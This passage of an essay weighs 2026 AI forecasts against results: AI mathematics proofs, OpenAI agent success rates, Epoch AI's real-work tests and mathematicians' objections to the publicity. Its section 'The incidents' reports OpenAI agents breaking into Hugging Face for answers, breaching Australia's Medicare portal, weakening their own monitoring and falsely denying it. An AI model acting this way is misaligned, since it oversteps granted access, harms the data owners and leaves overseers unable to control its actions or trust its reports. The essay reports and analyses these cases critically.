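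Marcus's better reason is that mathematics has Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years building, while medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison is a little unfair, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software. But Marcus deserves credit for predicting in 2024 that AI would improve faster where a computer can verify the answers.

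People who fear AI give almost the same explanation for its success in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He believes this includes AI research, so AI could soon get better at making AI. Häggström agrees, and thinks the best systems may be able to start improving themselves within months. He and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of the world can be tested as definitely as mathematics.

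The AAAI respondents who expected symbolic methods to matter could also cite Lean, which checks proofs symbolically, as some support. However, checking a proof is different from having the idea for it, and nobody can measure whether a system is "at least half" symbolic.

### Research tasks and staff work

AI research is one place to test whether the success spreads. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its deadline for building a "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

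A follow-up report in November gave figures for work the agents finished with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists them:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of the jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% figure counts against the idea that AI soon masters whatever a computer can test, because a computer can test much of that code. Udinmwen (2026) also reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

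OpenAI is judging its own forecast here, so some suspicion is fair. An "intern" that fails about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day still needs a lot of direction. But a company that only wanted to impress people would probably not have published the 25% figure. Häggström's worry about runaway improvement has some basis, since the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but the figures don't show improvement of that kind.

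Epoch AI, a research group outside the labs, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff graded the answers by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

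The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. They also rated their own work above better work by people. These are failures of judgement, which is hard to train when no program can check the answer. The test was small and run by one organisation, but its results fit Marcus's explanation well. The 17-point gap between models that tie on benchmarks also supports the old complaint that benchmark scores are a poor guide for customers to how useful a model will be.

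### What mathematicians objected to

Mathematicians had objected to the publicity before most of these results appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on 2 June 2026, after a conference at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Twelve of the 16 people who drafted it work at European universities. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

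The drafters object that publicity about AI misleads people by treating success at particular mathematical problems as a measure of how well a company's products reason in general. They explain that companies are so interested in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, which lets a developer produce and mark an almost unlimited supply of training exercises. Developers often assume that what a model learns this way will carry over to reasoning in general. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the drafters tell policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

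This argument is close to what the November 2025 signatories told von der Leyen, but more careful. Futurism presented the declaration as a rebuke to claims that AI can solve hard mathematical problems. The drafters say that companies have a strong incentive to overstate what their products can do, but their objection to using mathematics as a yardstick doesn't depend on AI being bad at it. If anything, Epoch's results strengthen that objection, because they show that AI can now settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years and still misjudge which findings belong in a report.

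They also complain about secrecy. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven, who convened the group, told Scientific American that after Google DeepMind announced a mathematics result in 2024, it took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Harris (2026), another drafter, argues in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that company publicity, and journalists who repeat it uncritically, give a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

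By September the question of ability was more or less settled. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on the 11th, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. *Le Monde* printed the declaration in French. The medallists accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They say that companies harm the subject by using such problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem was only ever a sign that someone had understood something new. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

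Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that people had already produced proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and he expects mathematicians to learn to interpret what AI produces. He may be right. The simpler proofs that followed the Exponential Time refutation are a good sign, though understanding 17 million lines of Lean will probably take a lot longer.

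In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists, arguing that a proof has to give people insight and that what Alpöge released therefore doesn't count as one. Even if mathematicians adopt that definition, the Riemann hypothesis is now known to be true and a model did most of the work of showing it, and those are the facts that bear on the AGI forecasts.

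### The incidents

AI safety advocates had mostly warned about how AI systems would behave, and several incidents in 2026 tested those warnings. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get answers it held. In June, another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

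In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfactory explanation. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

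Evidence now contradicts Anne Bouverot's remark before the Paris summit that there was "no evidence" of a risk of AI escaping human control. AI agents have crossed boundaries that their developers meant to enforce, interfered with their own supervision and given false accounts of what they did. The developers didn't intend any of this, and outsiders learned of it late.

Arthur Mensch's explanation, negligence, still accounts for a lot, including why an agent was able to weaken its monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the agent did so. That requires an account of how training produces agents that treat supervision as an obstacle, which AI safety researchers have been trying to give for years.

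The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. For AI to kill everyone, a system would have to evade control for a long time, resist efforts to stop it, and gain and use the means to kill on an enormous scale. The published cases mainly concern the early steps. They also don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and outsiders don't know how many runs went normally.

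The incidents also do not show that extinction is unlikely. People who expect catastrophe from much more capable systems and people who expect a long series of manageable accidents would both predict early failures roughly like these. Senén Barro's statement in September that there was no basis for calling an existential risk imminent therefore still stands, but it does not mean that the risk is known to be small.

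### Which doubts have held up

The doubt that has fared worst is that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. It is often linked to the phrase "stochastic parrots", from the 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Aaronson (2026) called his post on the Riemann proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to explain that he was joking because readers scolded him for insulting the models. One can still argue that Claude understands nothing, but that is now a claim about what understanding is, and it no longer helps predict what a model will fail to do.

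The signatories' complaint about von der Leyen's evidence has held up. A forecast made without good grounds can still come true, but officials who repeat unsupported claims will sometimes be badly wrong.

Their claim that the forecast was inaccurate has held up less well. On any ordinary reading, AI did approach human reasoning in 2026. It surpassed nearly everyone in mathematics, and on Epoch's tasks the best model was not very far behind a competent employee. A critic could reasonably insist that "human reasoning" has to include the judgement those models lacked, but the forecast was only that AI would "approach" it.

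The 50 million AI geniuses that Amodei forecast haven't arrived. A model that proves the Riemann hypothesis is arguably ahead of any prizewinner in one subject, but he also predicted better statesmen and technologists, and Epoch couldn't find a model that matched its own staff. This doesn't refute him, because he said it could take "much longer", but anyone who heard only the early date, as many investors presumably did, was misled.

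The AAAI respondents' doubt can't be judged right or wrong until people agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work. By that standard AGI hasn't arrived, so the 76% may yet prove right. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023, two years before the survey, and by their definition the 76% were already wrong. Even with an agreed definition, people would still argue about whether training models on endless machine-checked exercises counts as "scaling up current approaches" or as something new.

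Some of the next forecasts will be easier to check. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, a period that ends in September 2027. Häggström's forecast of "within months" should reach its end sooner. It would help if the sceptics also named something they think AI won't be able to do by then.
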